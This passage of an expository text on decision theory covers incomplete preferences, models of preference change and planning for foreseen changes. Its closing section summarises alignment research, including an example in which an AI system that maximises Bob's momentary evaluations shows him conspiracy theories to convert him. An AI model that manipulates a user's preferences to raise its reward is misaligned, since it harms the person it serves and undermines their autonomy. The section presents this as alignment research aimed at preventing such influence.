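She would therefore have to like a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as much as a 55% chance. Since she wants to win, her preferences can't be both complete and convex. If they are incomplete, there is no contradiction, and taking the mixture shows only that she didn't strictly prefer the lottery.

In general, if her ranges end at a for one bet and b for the other, complete and convex preferences require ½(½ + (a + b)/2) to be at least the smaller of a and b. Many standard theories of aversion to unknown odds use a set of probabilities, and these impose the stronger requirement that a + b be at most 1. Among subjects who gave a range, a + b averaged 1.26.

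Choices fitted expected utility in 53% of rounds. Subjects gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and 90% of these rounds were inconsistent with the standard theories. More importantly, 43% of them, or about one in six of all rounds, were inconsistent with any complete and convex preferences that meet a weak form of transitivity. Some 73% of subjects had at least one such inconsistency, though not always in a round with a range, and 42% had three or more.

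Subjects randomised between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%, but neither could explain the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues consider the 30% a lower bound for gaps, because people who seem to be hedging may also have gaps. However, that figure includes a few rounds in which subjects gave no range, and some of those may be errors.

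### Squares and rectangles

The clearest evidence that people distinguish indifference from incomparability comes from subjects' comparisons of two pairs of shapes. One pair was squares, which subjects could compare by the length of one side. The other was rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares, but subjects had to consider both height and width to compare them.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
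|---|---|---|
| bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| gave 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| were inconsistent with complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape in both pairs, so an observer who saw only their bets would have found little difference between the pairs. But they usually treated the squares as an even bet and were much more likely to give a range for the rectangles. We would expect this if gaps arise when people have to weigh one feature against another, as our chooser does with security and music.

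Inattention doesn't explain these results well. Subjects spent a median of 40 seconds on rounds that were inconsistent with complete and convex preferences, and 35 seconds on the others. Among those who answered at least four of the five quiz questions correctly at the first attempt, 63% were inconsistent at least once, compared with 73% of all subjects. A careful subject could still have misunderstood the task and used the range to report how unsure she felt, though this is less likely because the screen explained how each answer would affect her payment.

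The argument also assumes that subjects considered each possible lottery separately. Someone who considered them all together could work out that reporting the midpoint of her range would give her a better chance of winning than reporting the range, and so would never report a range. Such people would make gaps harder to find, so violations of this assumption would not make the estimate too high.

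Halevy and colleagues compared their results with a version of Bewley's model in which people randomise when they can't rank two bets. Under the model, someone who thinks there is a 40% to 60% chance that the left-hand shape is larger should give that range for both bets. If she thinks the chance is 60% to 80%, she should give 20% to 40% for the other shape. Either way, the four limits average 50%. In about half of the rounds with a range, the average was between 49% and 51%. The model therefore does well with few assumptions, although a subject who placed both ranges around the middle would produce the same average. Halevy and colleagues add that they didn't design the experiment to test the model.

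They also criticise the direct method. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects had no way to express a preference for randomising, so someone who would rather toss a coin to decide between two gambles than choose one herself might have said she didn't know. Halevy and colleagues add that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in a subject's interest.

But their own method works only for certain kinds of options. All their subjects wanted to bet on the larger shape, so any gaps in their preferences came from their beliefs about which shape was larger, and measuring the shapes would have closed them. The test also relies on exactly one of the two bets winning, which gives an even mixture of them a known value. Law and music don't combine in this way. A coin toss between L and C still leaves our chooser with one career or the other, and we can't work out from the odds what that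 is worth to her. To find out whether she ranks them, an experimenter would have to offer her small raises, let her defer the choice, or ask her.

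## Modelling a change of preference

An experimenter's findings about a person's preferences may be out of date a few years later. Suppose a student prefers a career in law to one in music, and two years later prefers music. Before choosing a formal model of this change, a modeller has to decide whether her tastes changed or only her information.

Some numbers make the difference clear. At first the student thinks there is a 75% chance that lawyers spend most of their time in court, which would make law worth 10 to her, and a 25% chance that they spend it on paperwork, which would make law worth 2. Law is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and music is worth 6. Here are two ways she could come to prefer music:

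- She spends a summer in a law firm and finds that the work is mostly paperwork. Law is now worth 2 to her, although she values court work, paperwork and music exactly as before.
- She learns nothing new about either career, but comes to care more about music, which is now worth 11 to her.

The first is an informational change, because her new beliefs and old tastes together account for it. The second is a basic change, which is a change in preferences that don't derive from her other preferences and beliefs.

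New information can also cause a basic change. Someone who hears that a close friend has died may lose all interest in parties, even though the news isn't about parties. To tell whether a change is basic, the modeller has to ask whether what the agent learned, given what she already cared about, was a reason for the new preference, not just whether she learned something.

Tastes can also change without new information. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a smoker who quits because she wants to be healthy and her friends keep nagging her. At first she still craves cigarettes and would smoke if nobody bothered her. After some months the craving turns into aversion, although her beliefs about smoking have not changed.

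A harder case is someone who finds out what she likes by trying it. In *Preference Discovery*, the agent knows all the objective features of the goods but needs experience to learn how much she values them. The paper cites evidence that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but make systematic errors in forecasting happiness. Perhaps our student would always have loved playing in an orchestra but only discovered this when she joined one. Her change of preference is informational if the modeller treats her enjoyment as a fact she was unsure about, but basic if he takes her utilities to be whatever guided her choices at the time.

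### Holding tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should never appeal to a change of taste. They treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and look for changes in prices and incomes instead. This is more plausible than it sounds, because in their model people value things such as the appreciation of music, which they produce from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves.

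Let M be the amount of music a person appreciates and Z everything else she values. Her utility function U(M, Z) never changes, but the amount of M she gets from an hour depends on her "music capital", which grows as she listens and plays. Suppose an hour with the clarinet gives a beginner one unit of M and an experienced player three, while an hour of anything else gives either of them two units of Z. If units of M and Z are worth the same, the beginner gets more from doing something else, unless she also counts the music capital that practice would build, and the experienced player gets more from the clarinet. Their choices can therefore differ even though they have the same tastes, because the experienced player produces more M in an hour.

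Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the opposite case. Past use makes euphoria more costly to produce, so addicts take more heroin if their demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its cost. They explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which clothes satisfy only while they are new in the right way.

They defend this approach by its results. In their view, explanations that appeal to changing tastes have been ad hoc and have concealed failures of analysis. The complaint is reasonable, since "her tastes changed" fits any behaviour. But a model with fixed tastes can also fit any behaviour if the modeller may add another hidden quantity like music capital whenever someone's behaviour changes, just as splitting outcomes could remove any cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the components of such production functions are very difficult to determine.

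The strategy is most convincing where it yields predictions. For example, Stigler and Becker predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce it a lot. If the prediction is true, it supports their model of addiction, but not the general claim that tastes never change. Since heroin acts on the brain, there is good reason to think it changes what its users want.

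### Three kinds of conditioning

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, allows for both kinds of change. He starts from Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent has a probability P and a desirability V for every proposition, and asks how these relate to her probability Q and desirability W after the change. Desirabilities are scaled so that their probability-weighted average over everything that might happen is zero.

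The simplest case is conditioning, where the agent becomes certain of a proposition A. For any proposition X,

Q(X) = P(X | A) and W(X) = V(X and A) − V(A).

The term V(A) is the same for every X, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The agent adopts the preferences she already had on the supposition that A is true. For example, suppose a guest prefers to bring white wine if her hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. If she phones and learns that they are serving fish, she will prefer to bring white.

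Often an experience makes something more likely without making it certain. For these cases Bradley uses Jeffrey conditioning. We divide the possibilities into A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and the agent's probabilities for them change. Then

Q(X) = P(X | A₁)Q(A₁) + P(X | A₂)Q(A₂) + …

W(X) = V(X and A₁)Q(A₁ | X) + V(X and A₂)Q(A₂ | X) + … − k,

where k is again the same for every X. Finally, in generalised conditioning, the desirabilities of A₁, A₂ and so on may change as well:

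W(X) = [V(X and A₁) + W(A₁) − V(A₁)]Q(A₁ | X) + [V(X and A₂) + W(A₂) − V(A₂)]Q(A₂ | X) + ….

The table applies all three to our student, leaving out constants that shift every option equally.

| What happens | Chance of court work | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 75% | 8 | 6 |
| conditioning: she learns that the work is paperwork | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| Jeffrey conditioning: she comes to think paperwork likely | 25% | 4 | 6 |
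| generalised conditioning: she comes to value music more | 75% | 8 | 11 |

Generalised conditioning can also be used to work out how the change affects the value of everything connected with music. If a summer school offers her a 40% chance of a musical career, and music becomes worth 5 more to her, the summer school becomes worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 more, provided her beliefs and her other values stay the same.

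All three rules assume that the agent's conditional preferences, meaning her preferences on the supposition that A₁ is true, that A₂ is true, and so on, stay the same. Bradley proves that if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms before and after the change, then keeping these conditional preferences fixed commits her to generalised conditioning. But experience doesn't always leave them fixed. Someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change in ways that the bare fact doesn't explain. A summer in a law firm might teach our student about paperwork and also make her hate offices.

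A modeller can deal with this by dividing the possibilities differently. Grüne-Yanoff (2011) reports in *Preference change and conservatism* that Bradley has shown some division will always work, because we can describe any change of preference as generalised conditioning on some set of possibilities. The general formula therefore rules out no change of preference by itself, but a modeller can still be wrong to claim that a particular division, such as court work versus paperwork, captures the whole effect of an experience.

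### Repairing a ranking

Sometimes all we know is that the agent has changed her mind about one pair of options. Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 model starts from that single change. It adapts Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's 1985 theory of belief revision, which concerns what to give up when a new belief contradicts old ones.

Hansson represents preferences as a set of ranked pairs, or as several such sets if the agent hasn't settled on one. An agent can gain a preference, lose one, become aware of a new option or lose an option. After each change, the model restores consistency while changing as little else as possible.

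Suppose our student ranks law first, then managing an orchestra, then music, then teaching, and she comes to prefer music to law. She can't keep all her other preferences, because preferring law to management and management to music implies, by transitivity, preferring law to music. Of the 24 ways to rank four options without ties, 12 put music above law. To find which of these 12 is closest to her old ranking, we count the ranked pairs she would have to remove and add to reach each one.

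| New ranking, best first | Pairs removed | Pairs added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| management, music, law, teaching | law over music, law over management | music over law, management over law | 4 |
| music, law, management, teaching | law over music, management over music | music over law, music over management | 4 |

These two repairs are equally small, and each of the other ten rankings requires more changes. Reversing the old ranking would score 12. If the modeller allows gaps, the student could instead stop ranking management against either law or music. This third repair scores 4, because it removes three pairs and adds only "music over law".

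Hansson breaks such ties by letting the modeller mark some comparisons as more open to change than others. If the student already doubted her comparison of law and management, she should revise it and adopt the first ranking in the table. But these doubts are an input to the model, so the modeller has to find out about them separately.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for keeping changes small. Revising preferences takes effort, old preferences may preserve the results of reasoning that the agent has forgotten, and people need some stability to carry out long-term plans. He adds that the agent may have a good reason for a larger change, and that Hansson's model has trouble representing such reasons. Suppose our student has turned against law because she can't bear working in an office. A manager works in an office too, so she now has a reason to rank music above management as well, but counting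 ranked pairs doesn't capture that reason.

### Changing what matters to the agent

Franz Dietrich and Christian List base their model of preference on reasons. Each option has certain properties, and at any time only some of these motivate the agent. She also has a fixed ranking of sets of properties, which they call a weighing relation. She compares two options by checking which one's set of motivating properties ranks higher.

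Suppose a career in law is secure but not creative, and a career in music is the reverse. The student's weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then security alone, then creativity alone, then neither.

| Properties that motivate her | What counts for law | What counts for music | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| security and creativity | security | creativity | law |
| security | security | nothing | law |
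| creativity | nothing | creativity | music |
| neither | nothing | nothing | indifferent |

If she stops caring about security, she comes to prefer music, even though she has learned nothing new about either career. The model also explains why preferences tend to change together. When a property stops motivating her, it no longer affects any of her comparisons.

But if both properties motivate her, she always prefers law. The model can't describe someone who still cares about security but has come to care about creativity more, because that would require the weighing relation to change, and the model holds it fixed. Neither rationality nor psychology seems to rule out such a change. The weighing relation is also very like a preference itself, so the model resembles Stigler and Becker's, since it derives changing preferences over careers from something more basic that doesn't change.

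### Criticisms of the Bayesian model

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with Hansson's and makes four criticisms of Bradley's:

- It is unrealistic, because it starts with new desirabilities for a complete set of possibilities, while real changes often start with a single comparison.
- It leaves out an important part of the process. The modeller has to work out how a reversal between two options affects the others before using the formulas.
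- It ignores useful information about how similar the old and new rankings are and about which options the agent had never ranked.
- If we add a measure of similarity between desirability functions, it may recommend the wrong repair.

The point about unranked options comes from an example with two students. Both prefer law to management and management to music, but only one also prefers law to music. The other has never compared the two. Both then come to prefer music to management, and later management to law. The student who never compared law with music can keep both new preferences without conflict. The other student still prefers law to music, so she has to give up either that preference or her preference for music over management. Bradley's model gives the two students the same desirabilities, so it can't treat them differently.

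This works only if we weaken transitivity and require only that preferences contain no cycles. If we keep transitivity, both students must prefer law to music, whether or not they have thought about it.

To support the last criticism, Grüne-Yanoff tries two measures of similarity on a case like the one with four careers. The first counts the options whose desirability changes. By this measure, moving law from first place to last is one of the smallest repairs because only law moves, but it reverses three comparisons. The second adds up how far desirabilities move. By this measure, swapping law and music is one of the smallest repairs, although it also reverses three comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the number of reversed comparisons matters more because it better indicates how much an agent has to reconsider.

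His criticisms show that Bradley's model gives little help to someone who knows only that one comparison has changed. But if reason doesn't determine where management should go, Bradley's model is correct to leave this open, and Hansson's model leaves it open too. Grüne-Yanoff also concedes that Hansson's model lacks information about degrees of belief and desire. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that it doesn't connect preferences with beliefs at all, so it can't derive the effect of learning about paperwork. Bradley's model is therefore better suited to tracing the consequences of new beliefs and values, and Hansson's to finding the smallest repair when we know only that a comparison has changed.

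Later work tries to connect the two approaches. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* models revision as a minimal change to preferences, with some preferences trusted more than others, and compares the results with Bayesian updating of beliefs. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* finds that, under suitable conditions, minimal change leads to ordinary conditioning for an agent with precise probabilities.

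### When a gap closes

Our original chooser had no preference between law (L) and music (C) that could be reversed, because her two utility functions, u₁ for security and u₂ for music, disagreed. If she stops caring about security, the modeller drops u₁. Only u₂ remains, so she now prefers C to L, and even to L+.

She keeps all her earlier preferences. She still prefers L+ to L and C+ to C, because both functions ranked those pairs the same way. In general, dropping functions never removes a weak preference, because anything true of every function in a set is also true of every function in a subset. It can turn a strict preference into a tie, but only if none of the remaining functions distinguishes the two options.

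Reversing a strict preference, by contrast, requires a new utility function. Suppose a lawyer comes to prefer L to L+ because she finds the higher salary embarrassing. Both u₁ and u₂ assign L+ a higher utility than L, so no selection from her old set can represent her new preference. In Hansson's terms, ranking the previously unranked L and C only adds ranked pairs, while a reversal has to remove at least one.

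Information can also close a gap, as when our applicant's teacher gave her reason to drop some of her probability functions. Dropping u₁, by contrast, is a basic change, unless she has only discovered that she never cared about security.

Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model this process as a series of steps. At each step, the agent ranks one more pair of options and keeps all her earlier rankings, until she has ranked every pair. Someone who starts with four unranked options takes six steps and may end with any of 24 rankings. Our chooser already ranks L+ above L and C+ above C, so she has four steps left and six possible final rankings. Transitivity also limits the order of the steps. For example, she can't rank C above L until she has ranked C+ above L.

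Their axioms describe an agent who becomes steadily more decided, so they exclude familiar cases such as a lawyer who once clearly preferred law but, after ten years of practice, may no longer know which career she prefers. Hansson's model allows for this because it lets an agent lose a preference without gaining the opposite one.

### Choices at two dates

Suppose an observer saw our chooser take L over C two years ago and now sees her take C over L. If the options are the same, she can't have had the same strict preference both times. But her preferences may not have changed, because someone who is indifferent between L and C, or who doesn't rank them against each other, might take either.

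Small raises and repeated offers help distinguish a reversed preference from a closed gap. If she used to choose L even over C+, and now chooses C even over L+, her preference has probably reversed. If she used to choose sometimes C and sometimes L+ when offered both, but now always chooses C, a gap in her preferences has probably closed. In both cases, an observer who combined her choices from the two dates would find violations of the weak axiom. Abul Naga and Papi accept such violations as a consequence of learning. Their agent might accept either L or C at the first date and only C at the second, so the choices are consistent within each date but not across the two.

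An observer who lets preferences change between dates therefore needs several choices from each date. The shopper who bought more of whichever good was more expensive violated the generalised axiom with two purchases. If she made them a year apart and her tastes could change in between, they would not violate it, because a single purchase cannot be inconsistent with itself. If tastes could change before every choice, any behaviour would satisfy the axioms.

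A consistent record of purchases doesn't prove that someone's tastes are stable either. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which a person whose tastes change still follows a consumption plan that a single unchanging utility function could represent.

A theory of preference change can be made testable by limiting the changes it allows. In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) allow a change only if the agent can justify it by making some attribute of the options relevant or irrelevant. For example, an employer who stops discriminating by race between two candidates has to make race irrelevant. This justification fails if he still chooses by race between other pairs of candidates.

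The observer can distinguish new information from new tastes by offering a choice in which the information no longer matters. Suppose a law firm guarantees our student that she will work mainly in court. If she switched to music only because she learned about the paperwork, she will now choose the law career, which is worth 10 to her, over music, which is worth 6. If music has become worth 11 to her, she will turn the firm down. But she might also turn it down because she learned something good about musicians' lives, and the observer can rule that out only by finding out what else she has learned.

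## Planning when preferences will change

The student who switched from law to music didn't see the change coming. Someone who expects her preferences to change can prepare by binding herself to a plan, keeping her options open or avoiding whatever would change them. But she first has to decide whether to go by what she wants now or by what she will want later.

### A predictable reversal

Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. She prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, because they are worth 100/1 = 100 and 110/2 = 55. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and 110/32, or about 3.44, so she prefers the 110. As the dates approach, the value of the 100 grows by a larger percentage each day than the value of the 110. When the 100 is nine days away, each payment is worth 10, and after that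 she prefers the 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gives the classic analysis of changing preferences. The agent learns nothing new and uses the same formula to value payments every day. Her ranking of payments at given delays therefore stays the same, but her ranking of payments on fixed dates changes as those dates get closer.

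Strotz concluded that an agent who weights the future by its distance will keep to her plans only if every day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. If each day multiplies value by k, she prefers the 110 whenever 110k is greater than 100, however far off both payments are. She always waits if k = 0.95 and never does if k = 0.9. In our agent's formula, by contrast, the first day of waiting halves a payment's value, while the thirty-first reduces it by only about 3%.

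### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose that on day 30 the agent will be able to take 100 at once or 110 a day later. On day 0 she can give up 5 of the later payment to remove the first option. She would then receive 105 on day 31, which is worth 105/32, or about 3.28, to her on day 0. That is less than the full 110 is worth to her on day 0, but more than the 100 is.

A naive agent assumes that she will still prefer the 110 on day 30, so she doesn't pay, and on day 30 she takes the 100. A sophisticated agent predicts that her preference will change, so she pays. A resolute agent decides on day 0 to wait for the 110 and does so, although on day 30 the 100 is worth nearly twice as much to her.

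| Agent | What she receives | Which preferences decide |
|---|---|---|
| naive | 100 on day 30 | those of the moment, which she expects to last |
| sophisticated | 105 on day 31 | her present ones, given a forecast of what she will do later |
| resolute | 110 on day 31 | those she had when she made the plan |

Strotz called the sophisticated agent's payment "precommitment". He precommitted himself by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. A sophisticated agent who can't buy a commitment can still choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. For instance, she would expect to receive 100 and would not promise anyone the 110.

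The resolute agent does best by her day 0 preferences, but philosophers disagree about whether she is rational. She acts against a strict preference, which goes further than using past choices to decide between options she doesn't rank. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend her by arguing that rationality means following the method of deliberation that best serves one's concerns, even when a particular action it recommends does not.

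Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard case for this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that would make you ill for a day. You would have the money before the afternoon. McClennen and Gauthier hold that if you did well to adopt the plan, you should drink. Many people find this absurd, since by then drinking would only make you ill.

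Michael Bratman instead gives weight to how the agent will view her choice at the end of the plan. If she takes the 100, she will probably wish a month later that she had waited, so she has a reason to keep to her plan. Someone with a million dollars in the bank is unlikely to regret avoiding a day's illness. This seems a better way to separate the two cases, but it gives authority to a third set of preferences, those she has afterwards.

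*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects with inconsistent preferences were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. The researchers recorded how subjects evaluated their options as well as what they chose, because a resolute agent can make the same choices as someone whose preferences never reverse.

Strotz doubted that a person's preferences on any one date had final authority. He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate and one brother dies each year. He tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about how to divide spending between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. This suggestion favours the preference on day 0, when neither payment is near enough to be tempting.

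### Ranking menus

Strotz also wondered why people don't bind themselves more often. He thought they are unsure what they will want and what will be available, and so will give something up to keep their options open. Economists later modelled both the desire to bind oneself and the desire to keep options open by having the agent rank menus today and choose from one of them later. She ranks the menus at a single date, so her ranking doesn't change, and her later tastes only help to explain it.

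Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who like larger menus. His key axiom, which later writers call monotonicity, requires a menu to be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. A second axiom requires that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. For finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies these axioms exactly when the value of a menu A has the form

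V(A) = P(s₁) max u₁(x) + P(s₂) max u₂(x) + …,

where each maximum is over the options x in A. Each s is a possible state of her later tastes, with its own probability and utility function.

Suppose the chooser thinks she is equally likely to end up caring about security or about music, as described by the earlier functions u₁ and u₂. Law is worth 10 to her if she comes to care about security and 4 if she comes to care about music, while a career in music is worth 6 or 8 respectively. A training course that leads only to law is worth 7 on average, and so is one that leads only to music. A course that leaves both open is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. Someone who knew her later tastes would never strictly prefer the course that leaves both open to both of the others, because she would know which option she would take.

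We can't tell from the ranking how likely she thinks each taste is. We get the same values if we give the first state a probability of one quarter and double u₁, and give the second a probability of three quarters and multiply u₂ by two thirds. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) tries to separate tastes from beliefs by letting the ranking of menus depend on information the agent receives.

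An agent can also value flexibility because her preferences are incomplete. Kraus and Sagi (1999) weaken von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom so that the agent can only partially rank future decisions. They show that if she also wants her earlier and later choices to be consistent, she must value flexibility.

Other people prefer smaller menus. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer explained this by temptation. Their key axiom is set betweenness, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. With completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity for menus of lotteries, this gives

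V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima are over the options in A. The function u describes what she would choose for herself in advance, and v describes how tempting each option is.

Suppose a clarinettist can practise this evening or watch television. Practice has u = 10 and v = 0, while television has u = 4 and v = 5.

| Menu | Value | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| practice only | 10 | practises |
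| practice or television | 10 − 5 = 5 | practises, with an effort |
| television only | 9 − 5 = 4 | watches television |

The clarinettist would pay to have the television removed even though she wouldn't watch it, because resisting it lowers the combined menu's value by 5. Strotz's sophisticated agent would pay only if she expected to give in. If the temptation rose to 8, the clarinettist would give in too, and the combined menu would be worth only 4.

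Kreps's theory excludes the clarinettist, whose preference for a smaller menu violates monotonicity, and Gul and Pesendorfer's excludes the chooser who keeps both careers open, because she violates set betweenness. Someone who is both unsure of her tastes and easily tempted may violate both axioms. The theories also differ in that Kreps's agent adopts her possible later tastes as her own, while Gul and Pesendorfer's agent thinks temptation makes a menu worse.

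A ranking of menus shows only what the agent expects. The naive agent would pay nothing to remove the 100 from her menu, although she will later take it. An economist has to compare an agent's choice of menu with her later choice from it to find out whether her forecast is right.

### Transformative experiences

An agent may also be unable to predict how she would value an option because she has never experienced anything like it. In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul called an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way that nothing else could, and also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. Switching careers is another. David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) reconstructs Paul's argument roughly as follows:

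1. To choose by expected utility, a person must assign a utility to each outcome.
2. The utility of becoming a parent depends heavily on what living as a parent is like for her.
3. She can't know this, even approximately, before she becomes one.
4. She therefore can't calculate the expected utility of having a child, and the theory can't guide her deliberation.

Critics of the third step say that she could ask parents. Paul answers that statistics about other people are too coarse to show how she would experience parenthood, and that to choose authentically she must imagine the outcome for herself. But imagination may be no less reliable for transformative experiences than for ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their happiness about equally often for both.

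Reuter and Messerli argue that she may not need to know. Suppose her partner's wishes have a weight of 0.4 and entirely favour having a child, her finances have a weight of 0.35 and favour neither option, and the unknown experience has the remaining 0.25. Without the experience, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted wholly against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. This argument works only when the known considerations are strong enough, and becoming a parent might change the weights.

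Paul's solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, which gives the choice a "revelatory value". As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, someone can answer that question without imagining the life itself, so by Paul's own standard the choice would not be authentic.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

Even if our chooser could predict her later utilities, she would still have to decide how much they should count. Yoaav Isaacs holds that she should maximise expected utility using her current beliefs and utilities. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that the chooser ask which preferences she would prefer to have, but the chooser's answer could also change.

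Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that someone whose preferences will change treat her past, present and future selves as a group and average their utilities, giving each self a weight. Suppose she dreamed of a career in music as a child, now prefers law, and would come to like whichever she chose. She doesn't know how much she would come to value music, so she asks musicians who were once like her. If 40% of them put its value at 2 and 60% at 7, she uses the expected value, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.

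| Self | Weight | Value of law | Value of music |
|---|---|---|---|
| past | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| present | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| future, in the career she chooses | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| weighted average | | 1.9 | 2.3 |

She should therefore choose music, although she now prefers law. The preferences she would have as a musician don't count towards how good a legal career would be, because she won't have them if she becomes a lawyer.

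The result depends on the weights. If the present self had a weight of 0.7 and the future self 0.2, both careers would score 1.9. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. Future selves count for more if they will share the chooser's memories, beliefs and values, so a student who despises money should give little weight to the banker he might become. Past selves also deserve weight because they made sacrifices that the chooser now benefits from, such as years of practice.

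There are several objections to this:

- The method needs a common scale for different selves. Halving the musician's utilities changes none of her preferences, but it lowers the score for music to 1.55, and law wins. Pettigrew replies that one person's selves are similar enough to compare. This is least convincing when the choice would transform her.
- If shared values determine the weights, a career that changed her greatly would produce a self who hardly counted. The method would then come close to Isaacs's view in the very cases that it was meant to handle differently.
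- She may not remember how much she once valued music. She could average over several pasts she might have had, but only the actual one contained the sacrifices that give the past its claim.
- Pettigrew accepts that rationality alone does little to fix the weights and adds broader standards of reasonableness, some of them moral. Strohmaier and Messerli question whether someone should need to settle her ethical duties to her future self before she can choose rationally.

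The first two objections seem the most serious. The average is still useful for showing how much the future would have to count before she should act against her present preference.

### What decision trees leave out

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), Spohn raises a more basic difficulty. Economists usually model foreseen preference changes with a decision tree that specifies the agent's probabilities and utilities at each point of choice. Rules such as sophisticated and resolute choice then determine what she should do. Spohn argues that no rule that uses only this information can be right, because two situations can have the same tree and call for different choices.

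| | A holiday brochure | Street sellers |
|---|---|---|
| What she prefers now | booking a €3,000 holiday | buying nothing |
| How she can keep that preference | resolve to book in the morning | ignore the sellers |
| How she can leave it open | sleep on it | listen to them |
| Chance of a reversal if she leaves it open | 50% | 50% |
| What it seems reasonable to do | sleep on it | ignore them |

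In both cases the preferred option has utility 1 and the other 0, and a reversal would swap them. But she trusts her judgement more after a night's sleep than at the height of her excitement, and less after a sales pitch than before it. Spohn concludes that the tree leaves out whether she regards her later situation as better or worse for making the decision. People can differ about this, and someone might trust her rare excitements more than her sober moods.

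Another of Spohn's pairs of cases, about beliefs, is less convincing. In the first case, a patient can take a test that may settle whether he has a disease. In the second, a traveller has two possible departure times in mind and may forget one if he doesn't write them down. Spohn gives both cases the same probabilities, which imply that the traveller never forgets the correct time. But forgetting is dangerous because he might forget the correct time, so an accurate decision tree for him would differ from the patient's.

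The brochure and sellers cases avoid this problem. A modeller could still distinguish them by adding the agent's excitement or the sellers' pressure to the tree, but Spohn expects that someone could then construct a new pair. He doesn't explain how to add the agent's judgement about the two situations to the formal model. Pettigrew's weights could record that judgement, but not if they depend only on connectedness, because she is about as closely connected to her next-morning self as to her self after listening to the sellers.

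### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

Designers of AI systems face a related question when a system can change the preferences of the people it serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a state of mind that, like the state of the world, can change at each step. The system's actions affect both states, and each state of mind has its own reward function for evaluating what happens. The designer has to decide which of these functions the system should maximise.

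In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing scores −100 by his present standards but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. The total over three steps is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his evaluations, each made by his standards at the time, will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each of them either can lead to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Four of them show the range:

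| What the system maximises or requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| the person's evaluation at each moment | it converts Bob |
| his final evaluation of everything | any manipulation is acceptable if he approves at the end |
| his initial evaluation of everything | it prevents him from changing his mind, or helps him become a poet although he will hate the life |
| that no state of mind he could reach rates the result below doing nothing | often it may do nothing at all |

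They also point out that the same mathematics fits a version of Bob's story in which the influence seems welcome. This is close to Spohn's point about decision trees, and it suggests that a designer needs a view about which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift. If the judgements shift because people are still working out what they think, a system should follow their later, settled judgements, but it might ignore changes with other causes.

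Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers aim to govern how a system affects the development of people's preferences, not just to satisfy the ones they have. They want that development to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from users to populations. Kanwal and Tran's standards are more specific than a general call for legitimate influence, but the designer still has to decide when to ask for the person's endorsement, since Bob would refuse it before his conversion and might well give it afterwards.
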